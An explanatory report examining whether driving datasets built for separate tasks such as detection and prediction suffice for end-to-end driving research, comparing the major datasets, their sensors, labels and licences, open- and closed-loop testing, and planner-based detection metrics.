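# Driving datasets built for separate tasks, and whether rare-event data can make them sufficient for research on whole driving

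## The 2021 argument and the terms it uses

A driving dataset contains recordings from cars with cameras, and often laser scanners (lidar) and radar, together with labels for what the recordings show. Researchers use these datasets to train self-driving software and to compare methods. Companies and universities have published many since the early 2010s. Most cover one part of the driving task, such as detecting the objects around the car or forecasting where other road users will go.

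In August 2021 four researchers at Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, objected to this arrangement in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that most datasets of the time dealt with separate sub-problems of driving, "under the assumption that the set is sufficient for solving the whole", and they called this "insufficient for driving research". They cited nuScenes, Waymo's open dataset, Lyft's prediction dataset and Argoverse as examples. "The set" most naturally means the collection of sub-problems, so they reject the assumption that solving sub-problems such as detection and prediction will eventually solve driving.

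The claim takes up one sentence of a short position paper that reports no experiments. The authors drew on their own experience of building such systems, and on published research, company publicity and conversations. Alongside the claim, they asked industry researchers to share rare-event data and "data curricula for the full driving problem for benchmarks". They asked academics to work on the whole problem of a machine that acts in the physical world, including its data curriculum, sensors and shape, rather than stopping at the model as most academic work does. They also wanted more research on off-policy learning and evaluation, which means training and judging a driving model on trips that some other driver made. They saw a need for more complete simulators, and described CARLA, the open simulator that much academic work relies on, as still nascent.

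Hawke and colleagues never define "data curricula". In machine learning, the term usually means a rule for which examples a model trains on, how often and in what order. A curriculum "for benchmarks" is an odd phrase on that definition, because benchmarks are used to test models, not train them. Perhaps they meant a published training mix to go with a published test, so that laboratories could compare models without guessing at each other's training data.

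### Modular and end-to-end driving

The complaint about datasets grew out of one about how engineers build self-driving cars, which is usually as a chain of separate modules. Suppose the car is about to turn at a junction, and a person is pushing a bicycle along the pavement towards the crossing.

- **Perception** turns the camera and lidar data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class from a fixed list. The list has "pedestrian" and "cyclist" on it. A person pushing a bicycle is not quite either.
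- **Prediction** forecasts each object's path over the next several seconds. The class matters here: a "cyclist" may shoot across the road at riding speed, while a "pedestrian" will take some time to reach the kerb.
- **Planning** combines these forecasts with the route and produces a trajectory, the path the car should follow and when it should be at each point. In this case it might be to slow down and let the person cross.
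- **Control** converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

The design lets engineers debug, improve or replace one module without touching the others, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. Each sub-problem is also smaller and easier to solve than the whole.

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve also use the bicycle to show the weakness. Once perception has reduced the person to a box with a class, any information that did not fit in the box is lost. A human driver would notice that the person is on foot and glancing over one shoulder, but the planner receives only "cyclist, 1.4 metres per second". Hawke and colleagues judged modern perception extremely good, and control well understood except on slippery roads. They located the trouble in prediction and planning, and partly in the boundary between the two. Other drivers respond to what the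 car does, so a forecast made before the car has chosen its action will always contain some error. The part of planning that chooses a manoeuvre was usually a large body of hand-written rules, and such systems tend to break in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Hawke and colleagues thought that better prediction and planning within the existing boundaries were unlikely to be enough for self-driving, so the boundaries themselves probably had to go.

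Most public datasets follow the same division into modules. In a perception dataset, bounding boxes are the output to be predicted, while a prediction dataset can take them as input. If the division into modules is wrong, data divided the same way will be wrongly divided too.

Wayve proposed an end-to-end model instead. This is a single learned system that takes in sensor data and a goal, such as a route, and outputs the motion the car should make. Training adjusts the whole system together based on the quality of the final driving, so no one has to decide in advance which facts about the person with the bicycle to pass on. Hawke and colleagues expected ordinary control methods, which already follow trajectories well, to keep doing that job rather than have the neural network steer the car directly.

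The term "end-to-end" has broadened since then. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines its narrowest sense as going directly from a camera image to a steering command. Many current systems keep internal maps, object lists or grids of occupied space, but they still count as end-to-end because training ties all of these parts to the final driving behaviour. This can make a failure harder to trace to its source than in a modular system.

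Such a model needs the raw sensor data, the route, and the motion of the ego vehicle (the car that carries the sensors) recorded together in a single clip. A dataset can be excellent for detection with only some of these.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two basic ways to test a planner, and much of the dispute over datasets turns on the difference. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording. The model receives a recorded moment, plans a trajectory, and gets a score for how close the plan comes to what the human driver did. The usual score is the average displacement error, or ADE:

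$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - \hat{p}_t \rVert_2$$

Here $p_t$ is the planned position at time step $t$, $\hat{p}_t$ is the position the human driver reached, and the result is a distance in metres. At the next recorded moment, the model starts again from the human driver's position, regardless of what it planned before.

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it receives next. Chen, Platinsky and colleagues (2021) describe one such test in *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?* The planner proposes a trajectory. The test program moves the car to the first point on it, draws a new bird's-eye picture of the scene from there, and runs the planner again. This repeats until the 25-second scene ends, the car hits something, or the car strays too far from the recorded path for the recorded perception data to be reliable. The score is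 the number of collisions divided by the number of time steps.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model always plans a path that drifts 20 centimetres to the left over one second. In an open-loop test the error stays small because every plan starts from the correct position. In a closed-loop test the car is a metre out of place after five seconds if nothing corrects it, and the model's view of the road is one that no human driver in the training data had. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover as things open-loop tests cannot measure. An open-loop score also penalises a plan that differs from the recording, even when it is just as safe.

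Closed-loop tests also have drawbacks. They are slow and dangerous on real roads, and in simulation they are only as good as the simulator. Guan and colleagues list the gap between simulated and real images, random variation between runs, and the computation required among the drawbacks of simulator tests. They consider open-loop tests appropriate for quickly measuring, over large amounts of real data, how faithfully a model imitates human driving.

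"Closed-loop" also covers tests that differ considerably in strictness. Chen and colleagues let the planner control the car, but they acknowledge that the other vehicles need not react to it, which is a source of error. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It scores each plan with a short simulation on real recordings, and its second version adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path. Even so, *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a model in NAVSIM never receives a view that its own plan produced.

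### Lyft's answer in the same summer

Four weeks before the Wayve paper, researchers at Level 5, the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, published their own explanation of why the field was stuck. In *Autonomy 2.0*, Jain, Del Pero and colleagues (2021) blamed too much hand-engineering, too much reliance on road testing, and the high cost of putting fleets on the road. Like the Wayve researchers, they wanted a system that learns to drive from data, but their solution was to gather much more of it, hundreds of millions of miles, from cars with ordinary cheap sensors.

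Jain and colleagues also wanted simulators built from those recordings. The simplest kind replays a recorded scene with the test car in the original driver's place, which fails as soon as the car does anything that driver did not. If the test car brakes early, the recorded car behind it carries on and hits it. So the simulated traffic has to react, and they proposed learning its behaviour from the recordings as well.

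Chen and colleagues, from the same division, supported the case for cheap sensors with an experiment. They started with 1,000 hours of driving that 20 well-equipped test cars had recorded around Palo Alto. To imitate poorer sensors, they deleted every road user beyond a certain distance or outside a certain angle, then trained planners on the degraded data. For a wide range of sensor settings, a planner trained on 100 hours of degraded data outperformed one trained on 10 hours of the original data. After further training on 10 hours of original data, it came close to a planner trained on 100 hours of original data. Sensors with a range of 40 metres and a 130-degree field of view were enough to give useful training data.

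This is decent evidence that more data can make up for lower quality, but the experiment was limited. The poor sensors were simulated, the planner looked only 1.2 seconds ahead, and its input was a drawing of the positions of nearby road users, so the experiment leaves open what an end-to-end model would gain from footage from cheap cameras. The scores were also averages over Lyft's ordinary validation scenes, so they are not evidence that the extra hours helped with rare events.

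The two papers therefore ask for different things. Lyft's authors expected rare events to turn up if enough cars recorded enough miles. Wayve's authors asked companies to pick such events out and share them. (Lyft had already shared something: two of the four authors of *Autonomy 2.0* had helped to make the Lyft dataset that the Wayve paper cites as insufficient.)

Both groups worked for companies with a financial stake in learned driving. Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet (2021) announced on 20 July, four days after *Autonomy 2.0* appeared, that it had completed its purchase of Level 5, with more than 300 staff. Wayve's whole business is end-to-end driving. Alex Kendall, who wrote Wayve's 2021 paper with Vijay Badrinarayanan and two others, co-founded the company and runs it, and Badrinarayanan is now its vice president of AI. Wayve had raised $2.8 billion by July 2026, according to Shirouzu's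 Reuters report *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*. In September Wayve (2026) and Uber began supervised autonomous rides in London. A company that sells a holistic driver has reason to judge data about separate parts inadequate, though that doesn't make the 2021 claim wrong. Other companies with as much at stake disagree about the design. Waymo, which now uses end-to-end AI alongside rules and detailed maps, told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

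### What a dataset can lack

"Insufficient" is a vague charge until one knows what is missing. It helps to separate three things.

A dataset can lack **inputs and outputs** such as the route, raw images, or a record of the ego vehicle's motion. The route matters because the same view of a junction calls for different driving depending on whether the car is to turn or go straight on. Waymo's motion dataset lacks raw images. It supplies embeddings, which are numerical summaries, instead of the camera images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also from Waymo, says that this makes full end-to-end research difficult for outsiders.

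A dataset can contain every input and output an end-to-end model needs and still lack **rare events** because almost all of its driving is uneventful. Xu and colleagues make this complaint about the real-world datasets commonly used for end-to-end research.

A dataset can also lack **traffic that reacts** to the car. Every recording lacks this, because the other drivers were responding to the human at the wheel that day and cannot respond to anyone else. Better sensors or more miles will not help; researchers have to build a simulator around the recording or test the model on a road.

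*TaCarla* (Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same list of reasons for building a new simulated dataset: perception datasets generally lack planning data, planning datasets mostly show a car going forward, and many real datasets have no proper closed-loop test. The second problem is a little broader than a lack of rare events, because ordinary lane changes can also be scarce in a dataset without being rare on the road.

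It is also unclear what the data are insufficient for. Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, distinguish a data problem from an evaluation problem. In a data problem, nobody can train a capable method because the existing data lack scale or variety. In an evaluation problem, people can build methods but cannot conclusively measure or compare them. The first usually calls for more data, and the second for careful selection, accurate labels and a good metric. The researchers consider confusing the two a common and costly mistake.

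Missing data can affect training and testing differently. Without raw images, a camera-based end-to-end model can be neither trained nor tested. A model can learn a good deal by imitating recordings in which nobody reacts to it, but those recordings cannot show how it would cope with traffic that does. A few hundred well-chosen clips of rare events might make a useful test and still be far too few to train on. The sentence in the Wayve paper does not specify training or testing, but it very likely covers both, since the paper asks for benchmarks, which suggests testing, and for curricula, which suggests training.

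## What the main driving datasets record and which task each was built for

Hawke and colleagues named particular datasets, so their claim is easy to check against what those datasets contain. Most driving datasets come with a task that their makers score, often on a public ranking. The task explains much about the rest of the dataset, including which sensor data the makers released, how many hours they covered, and whether people or software labelled the data.

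### Perception

KITTI, from 2012, set the pattern for later driving datasets. Its makers recorded it in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, with forward-facing stereo cameras, a lidar, and a GPS and motion sensor. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, describe it as the central reference point for tasks such as detecting objects, judging depth from two cameras and estimating the car's own movement. It has only 22 scenes, about an hour and a half of driving, with no night or rain, and labels only for objects in front of the car. Published counts of its 3D boxes range from 80,000 in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) to 200,000 in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), so small differences in comparison tables of this kind mean little.

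Caesar and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy wanted a dataset with the full set of sensors that a self-driving car carries. They drove two small electric cars around Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar that together covered every direction around the car. From a large body of recordings they chose 15 hours, and from those they picked 1,000 "interesting" 20-second scenes, looking for busy junctions, construction sites, ambulances, animals and jaywalkers. Annotators drew a 3D box around each object twice for every second of driving and sorted the objects into 23 classes.

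The nuScenes paper defines scores for detection and tracking. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the labelled centre on the ground, and the paper uses four such distances, from half a metre to four metres. The release also includes data that these two tasks don't need, such as detailed maps, readings of the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, and "baseline routes", which show the path the car should take if nothing were in the way.

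Waymo's perception dataset, also from 2019, is about as long as nuScenes but has far more labels. Sun and colleagues released 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five lidars and with five cameras that cover the front and sides but not the rear. Human annotators labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs ten times a second, producing about 12 million 3D boxes, compared with 1.4 million in nuScenes. The lidar labels still include only 620 cyclist tracks, compared with 60,000 for vehicles. The ranked tasks were again detection and tracking. Sun and colleagues expected to add others later, including "imitative planning", but Waymo's version history lists mostly more perception labels instead, plus 3D maps in 2023. Waymo released its end-to-end driving data in 2025 as a separate dataset of rare situations.

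### Prediction

A few hours of driving are enough to train a decent object detector but contain too little movement to train a good forecaster. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) leaves perception datasets out of its comparison for this reason. Labelling hundreds of hours by hand would cost too much, so prediction datasets mostly rely on software labels. A forecasting model takes in a map and tracks, which record each road user's position and speed at each moment, so a dataset's makers can leave out the camera images without affecting the task on which models are ranked.

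Argoverse 1, which the self-driving company Argo published in 2019, consists of two datasets. The tracking dataset has 113 scenes from Miami and Pittsburgh with camera and lidar data, at most an hour of driving in total. The forecasting dataset has 320 hours, cut into five-second clips, and a model has to predict one vehicle's path over the next three seconds. Its makers favoured clips with lane changes, turns and junctions.

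Lyft's prediction dataset, from 2020, is longer still at 1,118 hours, but all the driving took place on about 10 kilometres of road in Palo Alto. Its tracks come from the perception software that ran live in the cars. Such software loses track of objects and then picks them up again as new ones, which probably helps explain why the average Lyft track lasts only 1.8 seconds, compared with seven seconds in Waymo's motion dataset.

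Ettinger and colleagues built that motion dataset, Waymo Open Motion, from 574 hours of driving in six US cities. They searched a much larger store of recordings for moments when two road users had to deal with each other, such as merges, unprotected turns, and pedestrians crossing in front of cars. For labels they used slower and more accurate software that works after the drive, when it can use what happened later to interpret each moment. The standard test gives a model up to eight road users in a scene and asks where they will be over the next eight seconds. One of the main scores is an extension of the average displacement error:

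$$\mathrm{minADE} = \frac{1}{TA}\,\min_{k}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_{a,t} - s^{k}_{a,t}\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{s}_{a,t}$ is the actual position of road user $a$ at time $t$, and $s^{k}_{a,t}$ is its position in the model's $k$-th guess. $A$ is the number of road users and $T$ the number of time steps. The model may make several guesses, and only the closest one counts. The score does not cover what the ego vehicle should do.

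Argoverse 2 followed the same approach on a larger scale. According to Schwarzkopf and colleagues, it expanded detection, tracking and forecasting, and supported new work on building maps from sensor data and identifying outdated maps. They considered adding their own map labels to it, but recorded a new dataset instead because Argoverse 2 lacks the complicated street layouts of European cities and its sensor data are not precise enough for tests at long range.

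### Planning

The nuPlan paper came out in June 2021, two months before Wayve's, and its subtitle describes nuPlan as a closed-loop planning benchmark. So at least one public project was already focused on the driving decision itself. *ReDrive* (2026), which trains on nuPlan, reports that the dataset has about 1,200 hours from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with more than 30 types of scenario, such as lane changes and unprotected turns.

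Only 120 of nuPlan's roughly 1,200 hours include the full sensor data, from eight cameras and five lidars. For the rest, a planner has to start from boxes and maps that software produced. Most of nuPlan is therefore data for studying planning alone, and researchers who study the whole driving task use the remaining tenth.

They often use much less than a tenth. A version called OpenScene reduces the sensor data to two frames a second, and the NAVSIM benchmark filters it further. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports 103,288 frames in NAVSIM's training split, which at two frames a second is about 14 hours of driving recorded by eight cameras.

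### Whole driving

CoVLA is a set of real driving videos with automatically written captions and the car's recorded path. Its makers intended it for models that both describe a scene in words and plan a trajectory. It covers a wide range of common conditions, but Xu and colleagues found no mention of a particular effort to include rare and dangerous events.

The largest set of this kind is Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles, which the chip company NVIDIA published in 2025 and which has grown slightly since. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, the page for a labelled subset, lists 306,152 clips of 20 seconds, or 1,700 hours. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Which AV platforms are most commonly recommended* (2026) listed 310,895 clips and 1,727 hours, from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Some papers mix the two sets of figures. *CROWD* (2026), for example, lists the older clip count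 with the newer number of hours. Each clip includes data from seven cameras and a lidar, and 163,850 clips also include radar.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues noted in July 2026 that NVIDIA had promised labels for its dataset but not yet published them. In October, *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) still listed zero object classes for the dataset because none were available. The exception is the NCore subset of about 1,100 clips, which has 3D boxes drawn by software and a corrected record of the car's motion. The subset is about six hours long, roughly the length of nuScenes.

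Training an end-to-end model doesn't require most of these labels, because the target is the path the human driver took. This is the main reason a company can release 1,700 hours of raw sensor data, while the perception datasets contain only six hours. The labels matter more for testing, because scoring a planned path for collisions requires knowing where everything was.

The licence is also awkward for research. It allows use only for "internal development" of automated driving with NVIDIA technology, lasts 12 months, and forbids passing the data on. Its definition of confidential information includes benchmarking results. Caesar and colleagues, by contrast, released nuScenes under a standard Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it for non-commercial research. NVIDIA recommends its dataset for research on end-to-end driving, and researchers have published results based on it, but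 a cautious university might still hesitate over the licence's wording.

The best test so far of what such data can do is KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). It describes an end-to-end model trained only on public data, about 1,800 hours in total, including 1,650 from NVIDIA's set and 124 from the part of nuPlan with camera images. The model uses only a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, a few points along the route. Training took less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs. With the same weights on six benchmarks, the model performed about as well as the best published models that also learn only by imitating human drivers.

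The KE:SAI model also beat two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on 80,000 hours of data, about 46 times as much as it has made public. The KE:SAI model was trained partly on seven hours of scenes from AlpaSim, which may have helped it.

This is strong evidence that public data can now train a model to handle the whole driving task competently under test conditions. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can score well by keeping its current speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To avoid this, the KE:SAI researchers gave the model its speed and route points only in later stages of training, after it had learned to interpret the camera images. Perception labels were still useful, since the first stage used object boxes and road layouts as targets.

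*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses recordings from 28 countries that the company NATIX collected with several cameras per car. NATIX has published the first 100 hours and plans to release at least 2,000.

The table compares the datasets for which all the main figures are available. "Route" means any information about where the car was supposed to go.

| Dataset | Places | Hours | Sensor data | Labels | Task scored | Route and ego motion | Clips chosen for rarity? |
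|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe | 1.5 | Stereo cameras, 1 lidar | Human: boxes, front view only | Detection, tracking, depth, odometry | Ego motion only | No |
| nuScenes (2019) | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | Human: boxes in 23 classes, maps | Detection, tracking | Both | Partly: hand-picked as "interesting" |
| Waymo Open Perception (2019) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 6.4 | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | Human: boxes in 4 classes | Detection, tracking | Ego motion only | No |
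| Argoverse 1 (2019) | Miami, Pittsburgh | About 1 (tracking), 320 (forecasting) | Tracking part only: 9 cameras, 2 lidars | Boxes (tracking), tracks (forecasting), maps | Tracking, prediction | Ego motion only | No: biased towards turns and lane changes |
| Lyft Level 5 prediction (2020) | Palo Alto | 1,118 | None | Software in the car: tracks | Prediction | Ego motion only | No |
| Waymo Open Motion (2021) | 6 US cities | 574 | None at first; lidar from 2023, camera embeddings from 2024 | Software after the drive: boxes, maps | Prediction | Ego motion; possible routes from 2025 | No: chosen for interactions |
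| nuPlan (2021) | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,200, of which 120 with sensor data | 8 cameras, 5 lidars | Software: boxes; maps | Planning | Both | No |
| NAVSIM training split (2024) | Same as nuPlan | About 14 | Same as nuPlan | Same as nuPlan | Planning | Both | No: filtered from nuPlan |
| NVIDIA Physical AI (2025) | 25 countries | 1,727 | 7 cameras, lidar, radar in about half | Software: boxes for about 1,100 clips | None; for training and research | Ego motion; no route listed | No: wide spread of places and weather |

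### The four datasets that Wayve named

The Wayve paper names the Waymo Open Motion Dataset but cites the paper on Waymo's perception dataset. It makes little difference which one was meant, because each lacked something that a complete driving system needs.

In August 2021, **Waymo Open Motion** contained boxes, tracks, maps and traffic lights but no camera images or lidar data, so researchers could use it to train the planner of a modular system but not an end-to-end model. According to the dataset's version history, Waymo added lidar data in March 2023, camera embeddings ("not full images") in March 2024 and examples of valid routes in October 2025. The embeddings help only in part, because outside researchers cannot retrain the network that produced them or recover any detail it dropped.

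**Waymo Open Perception** had only 6.4 hours of images, with a precise record of the car's position. It had no rear view, no maps at that time and no route.

**Lyft's** dataset contained the most driving but, again, no images. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that such data are useful for planning. But a planner trained on these tracks learns to handle the errors of Lyft's perception software and may not handle those of another system.

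**Argoverse** had images in one part and 320 hours of tracks in the other. The tracks had no matching images, so researchers could not train a model on images and all 320 hours of driving together.

**nuScenes** does not fully fit the claim. Its clips combined camera images from all around the car with the car's motion, maps and routes, and its makers picked scenes with jaywalkers and construction sites. Xu and colleagues report that researchers later trained end-to-end planners on it. But it had only five and a half hours of data and no benchmark for planning. It was also a poor test of driving, since Xu and colleagues report that simple extrapolation from the car's past motion gives good planning scores on it without any images.

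Wayve was therefore right about the inputs and outputs of three of the four datasets, but on nuScenes it was right only about size and scoring. The missing routes matter least, because a researcher can work out a rough route afterwards from where the car went. Xu and colleagues did this for Waymo's 2025 end-to-end set by turning the car's next ten seconds of driving into a command to go left, right or straight on. This isn't quite the same as the instruction the driver received, because it gives the model a little information about the future.

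The claim was also about the datasets taken together, and here it looks stronger. A researcher could train a detector on Waymo's images, a forecaster on Lyft's tracks and a planner on nuPlan. The detector would recognize four classes of object, while annotators sorted the objects in nuScenes into 23. Ettinger and colleagues note that the forecasting tasks in nuScenes and Argoverse covered only vehicles, although both datasets have labels for many other types of object. The Waymo, Lyft and nuPlan recordings come from different cars on different streets, so there is no shared drive for testing the three parts together. Converting the datasets to a common format would still not show how the planner behaves when this detector makes a mistake.

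### Hundreds of other datasets

The best-known datasets are a tiny fraction of the driving datasets that exist. Yoo and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for every paper that cites at least one of five well-known datasets (KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset, Cityscapes and BDD100K). They found more than 26,000. A language model read the titles and abstracts and flagged papers that seemed to introduce newly recorded, real-world driving data. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand and removed simulated datasets and new labels for old recordings. That left 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 (642 in the appendix).

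The recordings come from nearly 50 countries, up from a handful in 2019. However, a few datasets account for the great majority of citations, and hundreds have few or none. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which dominate the research, cover only a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. China has produced the most datasets, but American and German ones receive the most citations.

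Citations are an imperfect measure of use, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge, since a paper can cite a dataset without using it. The search would also miss datasets released without a paper and those whose papers cite none of the five. More importantly for the Wayve argument, the survey did not sort the datasets by whether they support whole driving, so its total of about 640 is compatible with Wayve's complaint. The instructions to the language model listed many example tasks, from object detection to trajectory prediction, but not planning or end-to-end driving. The list was open-ended, so datasets for those tasks could still have been included.

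The neglected datasets can expose model failures. Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of bad weather in northern Europe and dense traffic in India, and it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give way to. They show selected examples without error rates, so the test shows that such failures occur but not how often. They did measure performance on a simpler task, in which general-purpose image models had to name the weather in 800 frames from northern Europe. Of the three models, the best at recognising light fog did so in 56% of daytime frames and 9% of night-time ones. Some of its other errors were differences over what "snowy" means. It called 53 of 200 clear frames snowy, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road.

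Yoo and colleagues accept that researchers may ignore most datasets partly because the popular ones are better made, but they say nobody has a systematic way to tell which neglected datasets are poor and which are merely specialised. They also note that a valuable dataset can be useless for a particular purpose. Researchers can't use a dataset of Indian traffic to study planning if it has detection boxes but no tracks, and nobody can add the tracks later if its makers never released the raw sensor data. Yoo and colleagues propose a shared platform for hosting and labelling such data.

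### From test sets to training sets

Schwarzkopf and colleagues describe how the purpose of driving datasets has changed. From 2012 to 2017 researchers mainly wanted a fair way to compare methods, and KITTI provided real recordings with human-checked labels. Between 2018 and 2022 robotaxi companies released larger datasets with more sensors and maps, including nuScenes and Waymo's. Meanwhile, other groups collected cheap dashcam and phone footage, which covered many more places and kinds of weather but at lower quality. Simulated datasets have also been produced since about 2016. Since 2023 researchers have also made new datasets from old ones by adding labels or converting several to a common format.

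The most recent change, dated to about 2024, is a split between data for training and data for testing. Researchers may now train a model on a very large dataset with software-made labels or none, such as nuPlan or NVIDIA's, and test it on a small, carefully labelled one that concentrates on rare events, such as Waymo's end-to-end set, which has about 12 hours.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues conclude that perception and end-to-end models already have abundant training data, and that it is harder to measure conclusively how well they perceive at long range or behave in rare events. They make small, careful datasets themselves, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The KE:SAI result supports the claim that training data is abundant for ordinary driving. It is much weaker evidence about rare events, because 1,800 hours of mostly uneventful recordings may contain very few of any one type.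 When NVIDIA announced its first open data for robots and cars, it said that developers typically train on only about 10% of the driving footage they collect, because so much of it is uneventful.

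## Why good scores on separate tasks need not add up to good driving

If a team connects the detector, forecaster and planner with the best published scores in one car, the car may still drive badly. The detector was scored on recordings it could not influence. The forecaster was given tidy tracks, and the planner was given boxes and maps with few mistakes. Nobody has scored the three together. This is the composition problem. Hawke and colleagues at Wayve argued from their own experience that the parts would not add up to good driving. Other researchers have run experiments on the question since 2018, mostly in simulators, and some of the results support Wayve's view better than others.

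### Objects that are not on the list

The nuScenes detection task covers 10 of the 23 classes that the dataset's annotators labelled, according to Caesar and colleagues. It leaves out animals, wheelchairs and debris, among others. A detector built for this task will at best label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. If it reports nothing, a planner that relies on it will drive as if nobody were there.

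*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street a child may run after it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be safer. A modular car can get both cases right only if the perception engineers include balls among the objects it detects and the planning engineers make it respond to them differently on each kind of road. They would have to do the same for every other unusual object.

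A longer list of object positions would still miss evidence that isn't an object. Tampuu and colleagues point out that at night a driver can infer a hidden car from its headlights reflecting off other things, and such a list has no entry for a reflection. Many systems also drop the detector's uncertainty when they pass its boxes to the planner, so the planner cannot distinguish a confident pedestrian detection from a doubtful one.

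How much this matters depends on the dataset. Lyft's tracks and Waymo Open Motion's boxes were filtered through a class list before release, so the ball is missing from the input, and researchers cannot recover it without images. The nuScenes images would still show a ball if the cars met one, and an end-to-end model could learn from it. This part of the argument rests on examples; neither Tampuu and colleagues nor Hawke and colleagues counted how often an unlisted object led to bad driving.

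### Detection scores and dangerous mistakes

Most rankings score detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A detector that reports more doubtful boxes gains recall and usually loses precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. The mean over all classes, mAP, makes up half of the nuScenes detection score, which researchers still use. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the formula as:

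$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_k)\big)\Big]$$

The five $e_k$ are average errors in the position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as "parked") of the boxes that match an object. The formula excludes objects beyond a set range, and within that range it does not depend on whether an object is in the car's way.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, objected that a detector's score drops as much for missing a distant parked car as for missing a car that brakes hard just in front. Missing a pedestrian who is walking away behind the car also lowers the score as much as missing one who is stepping off the kerb ahead.

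They proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the driving plan. They trained a neural network to forecast where a human-driven car would go, given a map and the boxes around it. For each scene they ran this planner twice, once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and compared the results:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\;\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\big)$$

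Here $o^{*}$ stands for the true boxes and $\hat{o}$ for the detected ones. The planner's output $p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \cdot)$ gives a probability for each place the car might be after $\Delta$ seconds, and the sum covers roughly the next four seconds. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the detector's mistakes leave the plan unchanged, the score is zero.

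Philion and colleagues then deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance or by speed. The nuScenes score was nearly the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also ran PKL on a leading detector of the time. The detector's worst mistake was reporting a nonexistent vehicle directly ahead, which made a real truck appear to be moving backwards. The planner predicted that the car would stop.

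To check whether PKL agrees with human judgement, the researchers showed people on a paid-task website pairs of detection errors in the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. Over 75 scenes and 730 answers, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with the nuScenes score 21% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose pairs on which the two scores disagreed, and some of the comments suggest that people misunderstood the task. Most importantly, the study collected opinions about danger and involved no driving. PKL also depends on the planner used to compute it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

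Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared lidar detectors' scores with how well a simulated car drove using them. They trained eight detectors and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 versions. They ran each version in the CARLA simulator with the same tracker, planner and controller, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic.

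The nuScenes score had the highest correlation, 0.85, with CARLA's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Average precision had a correlation of 0.81, and a planner-based score, which measures the distance between the plans made from true and from detected boxes, had one of 0.78. The correlations with the number of collisions were 0.91, 0.90 and 0.77, respectively. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting rewards defensive cars, which complete less of the route.

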